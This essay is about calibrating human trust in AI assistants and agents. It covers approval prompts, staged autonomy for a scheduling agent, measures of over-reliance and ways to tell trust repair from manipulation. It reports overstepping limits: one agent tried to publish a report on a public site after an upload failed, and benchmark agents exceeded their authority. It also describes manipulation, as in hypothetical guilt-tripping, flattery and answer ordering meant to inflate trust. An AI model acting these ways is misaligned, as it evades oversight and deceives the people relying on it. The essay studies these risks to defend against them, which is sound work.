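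Dietvorst and colleagues replicated the basic effect on a different forecasting task, but they didn't test professional forecasters, and they warn that people may not accept a much less accurate algorithm. They also note that tight limits on adjustments may be unhelpful when forecasters know something important that the algorithm doesn't. A doctor editing an AI-drafted discharge letter often has such knowledge. If she lowers a dose because she knows the patient's kidneys are failing, her edit improves the letter. But she may feel just as much in control after rewriting only the greeting, and send the letter with the wrong dose. To encourage the first kind of edit, a designer could leave the dose blank for her to fill in, then show the assistant's figure beside hers.

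### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent acts on the user's behalf, such as by sending emails, changing files or running commands. Its mistakes can do harm before the user has a chance to catch them, whereas a mistaken answer does no harm until someone uses it. Apologies may do little to make people comfortable with this risk. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) found that after a robot failed at a task and apologised, 30 participants' ratings of it recovered least on items about its autonomy.

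The usual safeguard is to have the agent ask before it acts. The best field data on how people respond to such requests come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with AI agents, including the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asked for approval of each action. The Decoder reported that new users switched to automatic approval of all actions in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki, the figure was over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, and the rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

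Experienced users may stop checking every step and learn when to intervene, which would be a sensible way to supervise a capable agent. The average could also rise without anyone's trust changing, if people who distrusted the agent gave up long before their 750th session. The figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments, so more interruptions don't prove better supervision.

Users who keep the approval requests may not read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for individual actions. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so a high rate is to be expected. But when the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command partway through a session, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests.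 An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces most approval requests with this check, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. But programmers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did, so many would have had no record to check for mistakes later.

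A stream of approval requests can therefore become something like the 2-percentile adjustment for someone who distrusts an agent. The requests make the agent acceptable by giving the user a feeling of control, but the user checks less and less. Fewer and more important requests may work better. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it put to them, compared with 3% of individual actions, though users may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger.

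*From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends letting low-risk actions go ahead, asking about risky ones and forbidding some altogether, with checkpoints that let users restore an earlier state. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that each request show whether the user can undo the action. It also points out that a refusal can fail because an agent that can't do something one way will look for another. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check stopped it. A refusal therefore has to cover the outcome, such as the report leaving the company, as well as the particular command.

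Undo helps only if the user notices the mistake in time, so users still need feedback. Some actions can't really be undone. For example, a user can't take back an email once the recipient has read it, but a short delay before sending gives the user a chance to stop it.

Automated permission systems also missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority in a benchmark cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a 2026 study of user-written standing rules. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

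### From previews to limited automatic action

Suppose a clinic manager distrusts an AI agent that reschedules appointments, because last month it booked two patients with the same surgeon at the same time. The clinic could give the agent more independence in stages, under conditions it sets in advance. This gradual approach suits scheduling because double bookings come to light within days and staff can reverse most changes.

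| Stage | What the agent can do | Condition for moving on | Condition for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Propose changes for 100 past requests, without touching the calendar | No double bookings, and no more errors of other kinds than staff made on the same requests | Does not apply |
| Previews | Propose each change for the manager to confirm, edit or reject | No double bookings in 300 proposals | Any proposed double booking returns it to practice until someone has fixed the cause |
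| Limited automatic action | Move routine follow-up visits within the same week, with a 30-minute delay before the patient gets a message | No double bookings in 300 changes, once those appointments have taken place | One double booking, or three changes that the manager has to reverse in a day, returns it to previews |
| Wider automatic action | Book new routine visits as well, but still preview anything involving surgery | None | The same as for limited automatic action |

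The number is 300 because that many requests without a double-booking would be fairly good evidence that the agent double-books less than 1% of the time. If the rate were 1%, the agent would have only about a 5% chance of handling 300 requests without a double-booking. It would have a 37% chance of handling 100, so a run of that length wouldn't be good evidence. At 30 requests a day, the preview stage would take at least ten working days.

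The clinic should count errors in the agent's original proposals, before the manager's edits. If she corrects a double booking, the calendar looks fine, but the agent still made an error that it would also make without her.

Her confirmations are weak evidence by themselves, because she may have stopped reading by the hundredth preview. With her agreement, the clinic could mix ten faulty proposals into the previews and keep them off the calendar. If she catches only five, 300 confirmed proposals are weak evidence of the agent's reliability, and someone should compare the proposals with the surgeons' schedules instead. The clinic could also show her only the previews that matter most.

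The conditions for moving back should take effect without anyone having to argue for them. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after its automated check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In the clinic, the scheduling software should apply the rule, so that the agent can't talk the manager out of it. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the agent should go back to practice, because its record comes from the old version.

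The manager should also be free to move the agent back at any time, or to leave it at previews after it has met every condition. If each preview takes her 20 seconds, checking 30 a day takes ten minutes. The clinic may decide that saving those ten minutes isn't worth persuading her to stop checking.

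## Testing whether an intervention has produced overtrust

If the clinic persuades its manager to stop checking the scheduling agent, she will rely on it more, but that is an improvement only if the agent no longer makes the mistakes she would have caught. Explanations, confidence figures and repair messages can also make a doubtful user trust a system too much. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which interventions improved appropriate reliance, five in which they made it worse and six with no explicit effect, so a designer can't assume that an intervention will help.

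### How raising trust overshoots

Some messages persuade people whether or not the advice is right, as explanations did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Mehrotra and colleagues describe the same problem in studies of computerised decision aids from long before language models, in which users trusted advice that was clearly wrong or irrelevant.

AI advice can also persuade people without any added message. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong. In its second study, access to advice raised people's confidence by about 46 points on a 100-point scale and lowered their share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points.

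A cue unrelated to reliability can also raise trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw answers without citations, while others saw one or five citations per answer. Some of those shown citations got links from a web search on the answer, and the rest got links picked at random from those found for other people's questions.

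Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In a regression that adjusted for participants' backgrounds, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but by 0.27 points less when they were random. Random citations therefore raised trust by only about 0.13 points, a much weaker effect than the paper's summary suggests. Participants could hover over a link to see where it led, but did so for only 9.77% of the answers with citations. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than answers without citations.

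*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence. The study showed 4,927 American adults search answers on topics such as inflation and vaccines. Adding reference links raised trust in AI-generated answers just as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. Some participants also saw a made-up figure for the share of users who had found an answer helpful, drawn at random from either 65–95% or 5–35%. They trusted the answer more when the figure was high. Coloured highlighting that showed where the AI was uncertain lowered trust. A designer who chose features by trust ratings would therefore keep the invented links and remove the uncertainty display.

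Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, attribute such effects to the mental shortcuts people use when they lack the time or knowledge to assess an answer. They argue that a good cue has to reflect something that makes the system trustworthy, and that users' trust has to match that quality. Random links fail the first requirement, while a real accuracy record meets it but could still fail the second if users trust the system more than the record justifies. Neither requirement depends on whether the designer intended to mislead anyone.

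A message can keep affecting trust after it no longer applies. A hospital might truthfully tell its doctors that it has fixed a fault, and the doctors might still rely on that message after the supplier has replaced the model. There is little direct evidence on this. Ding, Facciani and colleagues expected people to trust a chatbot less after finding an irrelevant citation, but saw no significant fall in trust over the next three answers. Participants checked citations on only 193 answers, so the experiment could have missed a modest fall.

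An older experiment shows that people can keep relying on a robot after it has performed badly. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot during a mock fire. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the robot first guided each of 42 volunteers, most of them students, to a meeting room. In some cases it entered the wrong room and circled twice, and in others it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm, and the robot pointed towards a back exit instead of the marked door the volunteers had come in by. The volunteers followed the robot however badly it had performed before.

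The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. Gizmodo points out that following the robot wasn't unreasonable, since the volunteers might have thought it was programmed to choose the best exit. That defence is harder to make for a further test, in which the robot sent six people towards a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Two went in, two waited beside the robot and two left through the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot again. *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (Wagner, 2024) still concludes from this line of work that people tend to overtrust robots. Nobody in the experiment was trying to raise trust, so it isn't evidence about repair messages, but it suggests that a trial in calm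 conditions may underestimate over-reliance at work.

An intervention may also reach people whose trust was never low, especially if the method for detecting low trust is inaccurate. In Li and Aral's experiment, frequent users of generative AI trusted its search answers more than others did, but reference links raised trust about as much in both groups. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constantly showing explanations failed to help overall in two of their three settings because people whose trust wasn't low relied too much on the explanations.

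### Three interventions with the same benefit

The hypothetical user from the first section disagrees with an AI on 100 questions, and accepts 28 of its 70 correct recommendations and 3 of its 30 wrong ones. A designer tries three interventions on similar users, and each raises the number of correct recommendations a user accepts to 49.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Total inappropriate reliance | Final answers right |
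|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 28 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 60% | 10% | 70% | 55 |
| A | 49 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 73 |
| B | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 30% | 70% | 100% | 58 |
| C | 49 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 30% | 30% | 60% | 70 |

A designer who measured only under-reliance would think the three interventions equally good. A designer who measured accuracy would prefer A but still approve all three, including B, which leads users to accept 70% of correct advice and 70% of incorrect advice.

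Like the purely persuasive explanation discussed earlier, B raises accuracy only because the AI is right in most of the disagreements. Someone who accepted every recommendation without reading it would get 70 answers right, more than B's users and as many as C's. If the AI were right in only 50 of the 100 disagreements, B would lower the number of right answers from 65 to 50.

### Discrimination and willingness to accept

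*Signal detection theory* separately measures how well people tell two things apart and how readily they say yes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to cases where a person first disagrees with an AI. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of correct advice that the person accepts. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of incorrect advice that the person accepts, which is the same as over-reliance.

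In the usual version of the theory, each recommendation gives the user an impression of how convincing it is. Correct advice is more convincing on average, but the impressions overlap. They form two bell curves of equal width, and the user accepts any recommendation that is more convincing than some threshold. The distance between the two peaks is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures discrimination. The position of the threshold, c, measures willingness to accept, with a lower c meaning that the user accepts more readily:

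d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28. Before any intervention, the user's d′ is −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03.

| | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| A | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | −0.52 |
| C | 1.05 | 0 |

All three interventions made users more willing to accept advice. Only A also made them noticeably better at telling good advice from bad, and B left them unable to tell the difference.

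C is the case most likely to mislead a designer. It raises accuracy by 15 answers and cuts total inappropriate reliance from 70% to 60%, but discrimination has hardly changed. This can happen when the user's threshold was so strict at first that few wrong recommendations came close to it. Lowering it led the user to accept many more correct recommendations and only a few more wrong ones. A fall in total inappropriate reliance is therefore weaker evidence of better judgement than it seems. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related argument that measures of accuracy and agreement can hide a change in how much evidence people require. It also found that subject expertise didn't protect people from such changes.

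The calculation assumes two equally wide bell curves. Under other assumptions, C might count as a small improvement in discrimination, so a designer should always publish the four raw counts as well.

### What the mistakes cost

C's lower threshold could still be a good thing if rejecting correct advice does as much harm as accepting wrong advice, but accepting wrong advice is often worse. Srinivasan and Thomason note that their total treats the two errors as equally bad, while a company that makes an assistant for clinicians may worry more about over-reliance, so they suggest weighting the errors.

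If accepting a wrong recommendation carries a penalty of 5 points and rejecting a correct one carries a penalty of 1, the user's mistakes at first total 42 + 3 × 5 = 57 points. The total falls to 51 under A but rises to 126 under B and 66 under C, so only A helps with these weights. A's users accept 21 more correct recommendations and 3 more wrong ones, so A helps only if the penalty for a wrong acceptance is less than seven times the penalty for a wrong rejection. For C, the limit is 3.5 times.

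The theory also gives the threshold that would minimise the cost for a user with a given d′:

best c = ln[(wrong cases × cost of accepting one) / (correct cases × cost of rejecting one)] / d′

If accepting wrong advice is five times as harmful as rejecting correct advice, the best threshold is ln(150 / 70) / 1.03, or 0.74. The user's threshold was 0.77, so they were already about as cautious as they should have been. They rejected 60% of the correct advice, but they distinguished it from wrong advice so poorly that accepting more would have done more harm than good. The only worthwhile intervention in this case is one that improves their ability to tell the two apart. If both errors are equally harmful, the best threshold is −0.82 and the same user is far too cautious. Whether this user's trust is too low therefore depends on the relative harm of the two errors, which a designer should settle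 before the trial begins.

### Running the trial

A hospital that wants to test a new explanation or repair message could proceed as follows:

1. Collect past cases with confirmed answers, including cases that the assistant got wrong, and agree on the cost of each kind of error.
2. Measure each doctor's trust, then randomly assign doctors to the usual display, the new message, or an empty version of the message.
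3. Have the doctors answer each case before and after seeing the advice, with "I don't know" as an option.
4. Count how much correct and wrong advice each doctor accepts after first disagreeing with it.
5. Withdraw the message, give some doctors a weaker version of the assistant, and count again.

The hospital should randomise doctors rather than individual answers, because a message about one answer can affect how a doctor treats the next. Srinivasan and Thomason assigned each participant to only one condition for this reason. The empty version of the message should look like the real one and take as long to read, but contain nothing useful. For example, its links could lead to unrelated pages. If the empty version raises reliance as much as the real message does, the real message's content isn't responsible for the increase.

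Dropouts can bias the comparison. If distrustful doctors leave one group more often than another, that group will look more trusting even though nobody has changed their mind. Li and Aral lost 2.62% of participants after assignment and found no significant difference between groups. They also divided people who saw identical displays into two nominal groups and confirmed that the two groups' results didn't differ, which is a simple way to catch mistakes in the randomisation or the analysis.

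The wrong advice in the trial should consist of mistakes the assistant has really made. Srinivasan and Thomason's simulated AI made errors at random, so it could contradict itself on nearly identical questions, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic. The trial also needs many wrong recommendations to measure a change in over-reliance precisely. If A's figures came from 30 wrong recommendations before the intervention and 30 after, the observed rise in over-reliance from 10% to 20% would be compatible with anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 28.

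To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in over-reliance from 10% to 20%, a trial needs about 200 disagreements with wrong advice in each group. To detect the fall in under-reliance from 60% to 30%, it needs only about 40 disagreements with correct advice. **A trial just large enough to show the benefit will usually fail to detect the harm.** The hospital could add cases where the advice is wrong, but doctors who learn the answers as they go would then see an assistant that is wrong more often than the real one, and might become more careful than they would be at work.

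These numbers assume that every decision is independent, which isn't true when each doctor makes many. The code that Ding, Facciani and colleagues published for the citation experiment also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although only 303 people gave them. If 30% of the variation in ratings came from lasting differences between people, the true margins of error would be about 1.9 times as wide. The overall effect of citations would still be statistically significant, but the difference between random and relevant citations would not.

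One remedy is a *clustered bootstrap*. A program draws whole users at random from the data, sometimes drawing the same user more than once, until it has a sample of the original size. It recalculates the result, repeats the process many times, and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error. Srinivasan and Thomason used this method for their low-trust cases, but not for the smaller differences across all disagreements.

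d′ is also hard to calculate for individual users, because z is infinite at acceptance rates of 0% and 100%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction, adding 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases. A doctor who accepts 5 of 7 correct recommendations and none of 3 wrong ones then has rates of 5.5/8 and 0.5/4, for a d′ of 1.64. If the doctor had accepted one of the wrong recommendations, d′ would be 0.81. With so few wrong recommendations, one doctor's score means very little, and only the average over many doctors is worth reporting.

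The hospital should also report separate results for doctors who began with low, moderate and high trust, grouping them by ratings from before the trial because the message can't have affected those. If the message helps doctors who began with low trust and harms those who began with high trust, the hospital should not show it to the high-trust group.

The last step of the trial tests whether the intervention keeps raising trust after the assistant has become less reliable. It applies Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust to a single cue, as Liao and Sundar recommend. In the hospital's trial, doctors who saw the message and doctors who didn't would both work with the weaker assistant for a while. If those who saw the message go on accepting wrong advice for longer, the message has made them slower to notice that the assistant has got worse. An immediate test with the original assistant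 would not show this.

Before seeing any results, the hospital should also write down a rule for ending the trial early. If one wrong acceptance counts as much as five correct ones, 21 extra correct acceptances offset about 4 extra wrong ones out of 30, a rise in over-reliance of 14 points. The hospital could therefore stop if over-reliance is at least 14 points higher in the message group than in the usual group. If it first checks after 100 wrong-advice disagreements in each group, this rule would almost certainly stop B, and would stop C about 86% of the time. It would also stop A about 21% of the time, by chance. The rule would be less accurate if the same doctors made repeated decisions or if the hospital checked the results every day, so the hospital should also fix the number of checks in advance. Someone with no stake in the launch should carry them out.

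### Monitoring after release

Once an assistant is in daily use, nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions people ask it. The company can log how often users accept advice, how long they look at it and whether they open the sources. But if users start accepting advice more often, the advice could have improved, users could have become better at judging it, or they could be trusting it too much.

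Reading time and clicks are only slightly more informative. In Li and Aral's experiment, people with more trust in AI-generated results clicked on them more and spent less time on them, so a fall in reading time may mean that trust is growing. But reference links raised trust and made people spend more time on the results, so steady or rising reading time doesn't rule out overtrust.

Source checks have a similar weakness. People in the citation experiment tended to check the answers they trusted less, so a fall in checking could be a warning of overtrust. But checking also varied with the number of citations shown. Among participants who saw five citations per answer, 59 of 101 checked at least one, compared with 24 of 96 among those who saw one. A company that changes the number of links therefore can't compare checking rates before and after the change.

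All of these signals are easier to interpret if a randomly chosen group of users never receives the intervention. If both groups check less over time, the cause is probably something else, such as growing familiarity with the assistant. If only the users who receive the intervention check less, it is the likely cause, but the company still doesn't know whether they accept more wrong advice.

Testing for overtrust requires knowing the right answer in some cases. Experts could establish it by reviewing a random sample of cases each month without seeing the assistant's advice. The sample has to be random because complaints and follow-up tests are misleading. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may not order the test that would reveal the mistake, so the confirmed cases will contain too few of the mistakes that overtrust causes.

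Even a good audit gives only a rough estimate. A sample of 200 disagreements might include 60 in which the assistant was wrong. If users accepted its advice in 12 of those, the measured over-reliance rate would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 32%. One month's audit would be enough to detect something like B but not to distinguish A from C.

Most products don't record what users would have answered on their own, so the company may not know when they disagreed with the assistant. *Beyond AI advice* estimates how often people accept advice they would have disagreed with by comparing people who receive advice with people who don't, on the same cases. In cases where the AI is right, for example, 60% of people might answer correctly without advice and 84% with it. The advice has changed 24 of the 40 percentage points it could have changed, so the estimated acceptance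 rate for correct advice is 60%. In cases where the AI is wrong, 40% might give its wrong answer without advice and 52% with it, so the estimated acceptance rate for wrong advice is 12 points out of a possible 60, or 20%.

A company can also test for overtrust after it updates the assistant. If an audit finds that accuracy has dropped, users should accept the assistant's output less often, at least on the kinds of cases that got worse. If they accept it as often as before, their trust no longer follows the assistant's performance. The company should then withdraw any message that cites the old version's record, tell users what has changed, and repeat the trial before it tries to raise their trust again.

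## Telling trust repair from manipulation

A message can do well in a trial and still be manipulative. Suppose an assistant tells the hypothetical user from the first section, "I worked hard on this, and you keep ignoring me." It adds this line only when its confidence is above 90%, which happens in 40 of the 100 disagreements, and it is right in 38 of those. Without the line, the user would have accepted 15 of the 38 correct recommendations and neither of the two wrong ones. With it, the user feels guilty and accepts all 40.

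Overall, the user now accepts 51 of the 70 correct recommendations and 5 of the 30 wrong ones. Under-reliance is 27%, over-reliance is 17%, and 76 of the 100 final answers are right. All three figures are better than those for A, the best intervention in the last section. Even d′ rises, from 1.03 to 1.58, although the user has become no better at judging advice. The improvement in discrimination came from the program, which decided when to apply the pressure.

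The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Massimo Renzo's view that manipulation can lead people to do what they have good reason to do, but for the wrong reason. This explains what is wrong here, since the user had a good reason to accept the advice, the AI's high confidence, but accepted it out of guilt. A designer can't detect this by counting right and wrong acceptances, and so also has to look at how the message persuades users.

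### What counts as manipulation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people endorse their new beliefs, but acknowledges that harmful manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence. Philosophers have proposed several ways to distinguish the two, which lead to different conclusions about when trust repair counts as manipulation.

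*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), an influential account, defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. But people can often see manipulation happening. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Buyers may know exactly what the agent is doing and still feel at home. Klenk also objects that defining manipulation as covert puts too much of the burden on victims, because it suggests that the solution is for them to get better at spotting it.

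Another account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. This fits subliminal advertising, at least as people imagine it, but it also covers a lot of harmless influence. Klenk points out that people often accept what a credible source tells them without consciously reasoning about it. A doctor who believes a colleague's report of a test result isn't being manipulated. The definition also leaves out some manipulation, since peer pressure can be manipulative even when its target thinks carefully about the consequences of refusing.

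A third approach treats influence as manipulative when it exploits a weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces an early version to Joel Rudinow, who defined manipulation as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Some recent work on AI combines the accounts. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, describes manipulation as exploiting weaknesses in judgement, often by hiding the influencer's intentions or avoiding careful scrutiny.

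The accounts disagree about quite ordinary ways of raising trust:

| What the assistant does | Is the influence hidden? | Does it bypass reason? | Does it exploit a weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows "right in 180 of 200 cases" because this raised trust more than "wrong in 20 of 200" | Yes, if the doctor doesn't notice the choice of wording | Partly, since the record is a reason but the wording isn't | Yes, people's sensitivity to wording |
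| Asks "Are you sure?" after every rejection until the doctor gives in | No | No, she decides that agreeing is less trouble | Yes, her tiredness |
| Reports truthfully that the hospital's pharmacists tested it and recommend it | No | Yes, if she simply takes their word for it | No |

The repeated question is the clearest case of manipulation in the table, but it doesn't count as manipulation under two of the three accounts. One account also classifies the pharmacists' recommendation as manipulation, even though it is the most innocent case.

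On Klenk's account, influence is manipulative if someone intends it to be effective but doesn't choose the means in order to reveal reasons. Choosing between "180 right" and "20 wrong" by which raises trust more would then be manipulative, while choosing the version that doctors understand best would be legitimate.

This account also covers systems that have no intentions. Klenk describes software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically installs the most effective one, which may use a manipulative trick that nobody intended. An assistant that learns which replies make users come back could pick up such tricks the same way.

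Klenk's account is hard to apply in practice because users see the message but not the reason for choosing it, and even the company may not know why its software selected the version it did.

### Four checks

A designer therefore needs questions that are easier to answer. Four checks cover much of what the accounts have in common, although each has counterexamples.

Checking whether a message is true rules out invented accuracy records and fake software updates, but it misses messages that mislead by selection. An assistant could truthfully report that it was right in 180 of 200 cases while leaving out that 15 of its 20 errors were in heart cases like the current one. The check can also flag honest mistakes. A hospital that publishes a wrong figure by accident should correct it, but it hasn't manipulated its doctors.

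To tell trust repair from manipulation, it is better for a designer to ask whether a message addresses what the user doubts than whether it bears on reliability. A test result bears on reliability and a friendly tone doesn't, but users can have other reasons for distrust. The firefighting robot in Webb and colleagues' experiment regained trust by explaining why it had refused to help. The explanation had little to do with how well the robot fought fires, but it addressed the players' doubt. Similarly, someone who worries about where a chatbot stores their medical history needs to know about data storage.

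One test of a message meant to raise trust is whether it would persuade less if the advice were wrong, which is close to Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust. Normal use is not enough to test the guilt-inducing line, because the program shows it only at high confidence, when the advice is rarely wrong. Researchers have to attach the line to wrong advice too, and it would probably persuade just as well there.

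This check doesn't suit a true accuracy record, such as "right in 180 of 200 cases", which is evidence about the system and reads the same beside a right answer and a wrong one. The record should instead be judged by whether it would look worse if the system were worse. Liao and Sundar recommend that the industry use "expensive" signs of trustworthiness, which help guard against deception because they impose a cost on the companies that display them. An independent audit could serve this purpose, because a bad system can copy a good system's tone more easily than it can pass the audit.

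**Would it still work if the user knew why it was shown?** This check catches a fake delay, which wouldn't impress anyone who knew it was fake. But it can miss tactics that work even when people understand them. The smell of cookies may still work on buyers who know the agent's purpose, and so may nagging. The check can also wrongly flag an honest practice. The test that mixed faulty proposals into the clinic manager's previews, described in an earlier section, wouldn't work if she knew which ones were faulty, but she knew its purpose and agreed to it.

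None of these checks settles every case alone. Still, messages about the system should never be false, and a message that would persuade users equally well whether the system was good or bad needs some justification other than its effect on trust.

| Intervention | True? | Bears on reliability? | Persuades less if the advice or system is worse? | Works if the user knows why? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
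| Fake "AI is thinking" delay | No | It would if it were true | No | No |
| Supporting reasons shown only to doubters | Depends on the reasons | Yes | Sometimes | Probably |
| Apology expressing regret | Depends on who is apologising | No | No | Often |
| Flattery | Sometimes | No | No | Unlikely |
| Errors early, strong answers last | Each answer may be | The order doesn't | No | Unlikely |

The entries in the last column are judgements, not experimental results.

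### A fake delay, an apology and a compliment

The "AI is thinking" message in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment had little effect, but it would have been objectionable even if it had worked, because it could succeed only by making users falsely believe that the AI was doing extra reasoning. Researchers often use such deceptions in experiments and explain them afterwards, but a product's users would normally never find out.

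An assistant that really makes ten more attempts at a question can truthfully show "Comparing ten attempts" while it works, then report how many agreed. That agreement helps the user judge how much to trust the answer, but a ten-second wait is no reason to trust it more.

It is harder to judge whether an apology is manipulative. A chatbot that writes "I feel terrible about this" is claiming an emotion that its maker has no good evidence it has. "We're sorry" from a hospital is different because its staff can regret the error and are responsible for it. Most people probably read a chatbot's plain "Sorry" as politeness, like a recorded apology for a late train, so it's unlikely to deceive many of them.

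Even a sincere apology fails the checks on reliability and wrong advice, but this doesn't make it manipulative. Someone who harms another person owes them an apology whether or not it restores trust. An apology becomes a problem when a company chooses the wording that brings the most users back, or uses the apology in place of a correction. It can also do harm when the errors continue, as it did with Perkins and colleagues' rescue robot.

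Flattery has no comparable justification. An assistant might tell a doctor, "Few of your colleagues would have noticed that," just before it recommends a drug. Even if the compliment is true, it has no bearing on whether the drug is right. Yet flattery may well work, since it was associated with greater persuasion in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

Praise can be useful information rather than flattery. Suppose the assistant tells the doctor, "You were right in nine of our last ten disagreements about heart cases." This is pleasant to hear, and it gives her a good reason to rely on the assistant *less* for heart cases. A designer can check for flattery by testing whether the praise changes with the user's record. If doctors who are usually wrong get the same compliments as doctors who are usually right, they can't learn anything about their accuracy from the compliments.

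### Putting the errors first

An assistant could also influence trust without adding any message, by changing the order of its answers. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias et al., 2025) provides some evidence on whether this might work. In the study, 364 people reviewed an AI's labels for 14 images, imagining they were either military operators looking for threats or moderators protecting children on social media. After each image, participants said whether they agreed with the label and then learned the correct one.

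The AI made at most one error, which was always a false alarm, meaning that it labelled something harmless as dangerous. Freel and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of 16 conditions, which varied three things:

- the setting, military or social media
- the severity of the error, as rated by 117 other people beforehand
- the timing of the error, which came on the first image, on the last, at a random point in between, or not at all

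Participants then rated their trust on a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the averages across both settings.

| Error | First image | Random point | Last image | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Participants who saw a severe error on the last image trusted the AI least. The timing of a minor error made almost no difference to their trust. Some participants who saw a severe error on the first image said the AI's later correct answers had changed their minds. One went from calling it a "bad AI tool" to a "surprisingly really good AI tool".

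This is weaker evidence for the effect of order than it might seem. A designer who wants to rearrange errors needs to know whether a severe error does less damage at the start than at the end. The difference between those two positions was 0.26 points, and Freel and colleagues don't list it as statistically significant. If each group had about 45 people, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, before any correction for the number of comparisons. The significant comparisons were mainly between a severe error at the end and either a minor error or no error, so they partly reflect severity.

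All of the significant comparisons were in the military setting. But in the overall analysis, the effects of severity and timing did not differ significantly between the settings, so the experiment doesn't establish that order matters only when the stakes are high. The experiment measured trust ratings after a single session and didn't test whether people went on to accept wrong advice.

Giving recent errors more weight can also be reasonable. If a system might have changed, its latest answers are better evidence of how it works now than its earlier ones. This is a mistake only if the system has stayed the same.

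Freel and colleagues are careful to say that they didn't test deliberate manipulation. They offer it as a hypothesis that a system could give its less accurate answers early and finish with accurate, confident ones, so that users leave with too high an opinion of it. They also list six warning signs for designers and auditors:

- showing answers out of chronological order so that accurate ones come last
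- adding confident summaries at the end
- timing reassuring answers for the end of a session
- making factual claims without sources
- hiding past errors or users' corrections
- rewarding a system for engagement or compliance, so that it learns to exploit people's biases

These signs don't prove manipulation. Suppose an assistant sorts a radiologist's 14 scans so that the ones it is least sure of come first. This might leave her with a good impression, because the assistant's mistakes will tend to come early. But it might also be the best order for patients, because she can examine the hardest scans while she is fresh. Only the reason for choosing the order would differ, as we would expect from Klenk's account. The assistant can reduce the risk by telling her how it sorted the scans and ending with a record of the whole session, including the errors.

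### Giving reasons only to people who doubt

In Srinivasan and Thomason's combined experiment, two doctors could see different evidence about the same patient, depending on how much they trusted the AI. For a seven-year-old boy with suspected laryngitis, a doubtful doctor would read about his cold and changed voice, while a trusting doctor would read that his tonsil pain might point to something else.

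There is a good case for this. People have limited time to read, and the doubtful doctor has probably already thought of reasons against the advice. Constant explanations also worked less well in these experiments. A colleague who questions whatever you seem too sure of is usually helping you think. The combined design does something similar by giving reasons against the AI's advice whenever trust is high, so it isn't biased towards acceptance.

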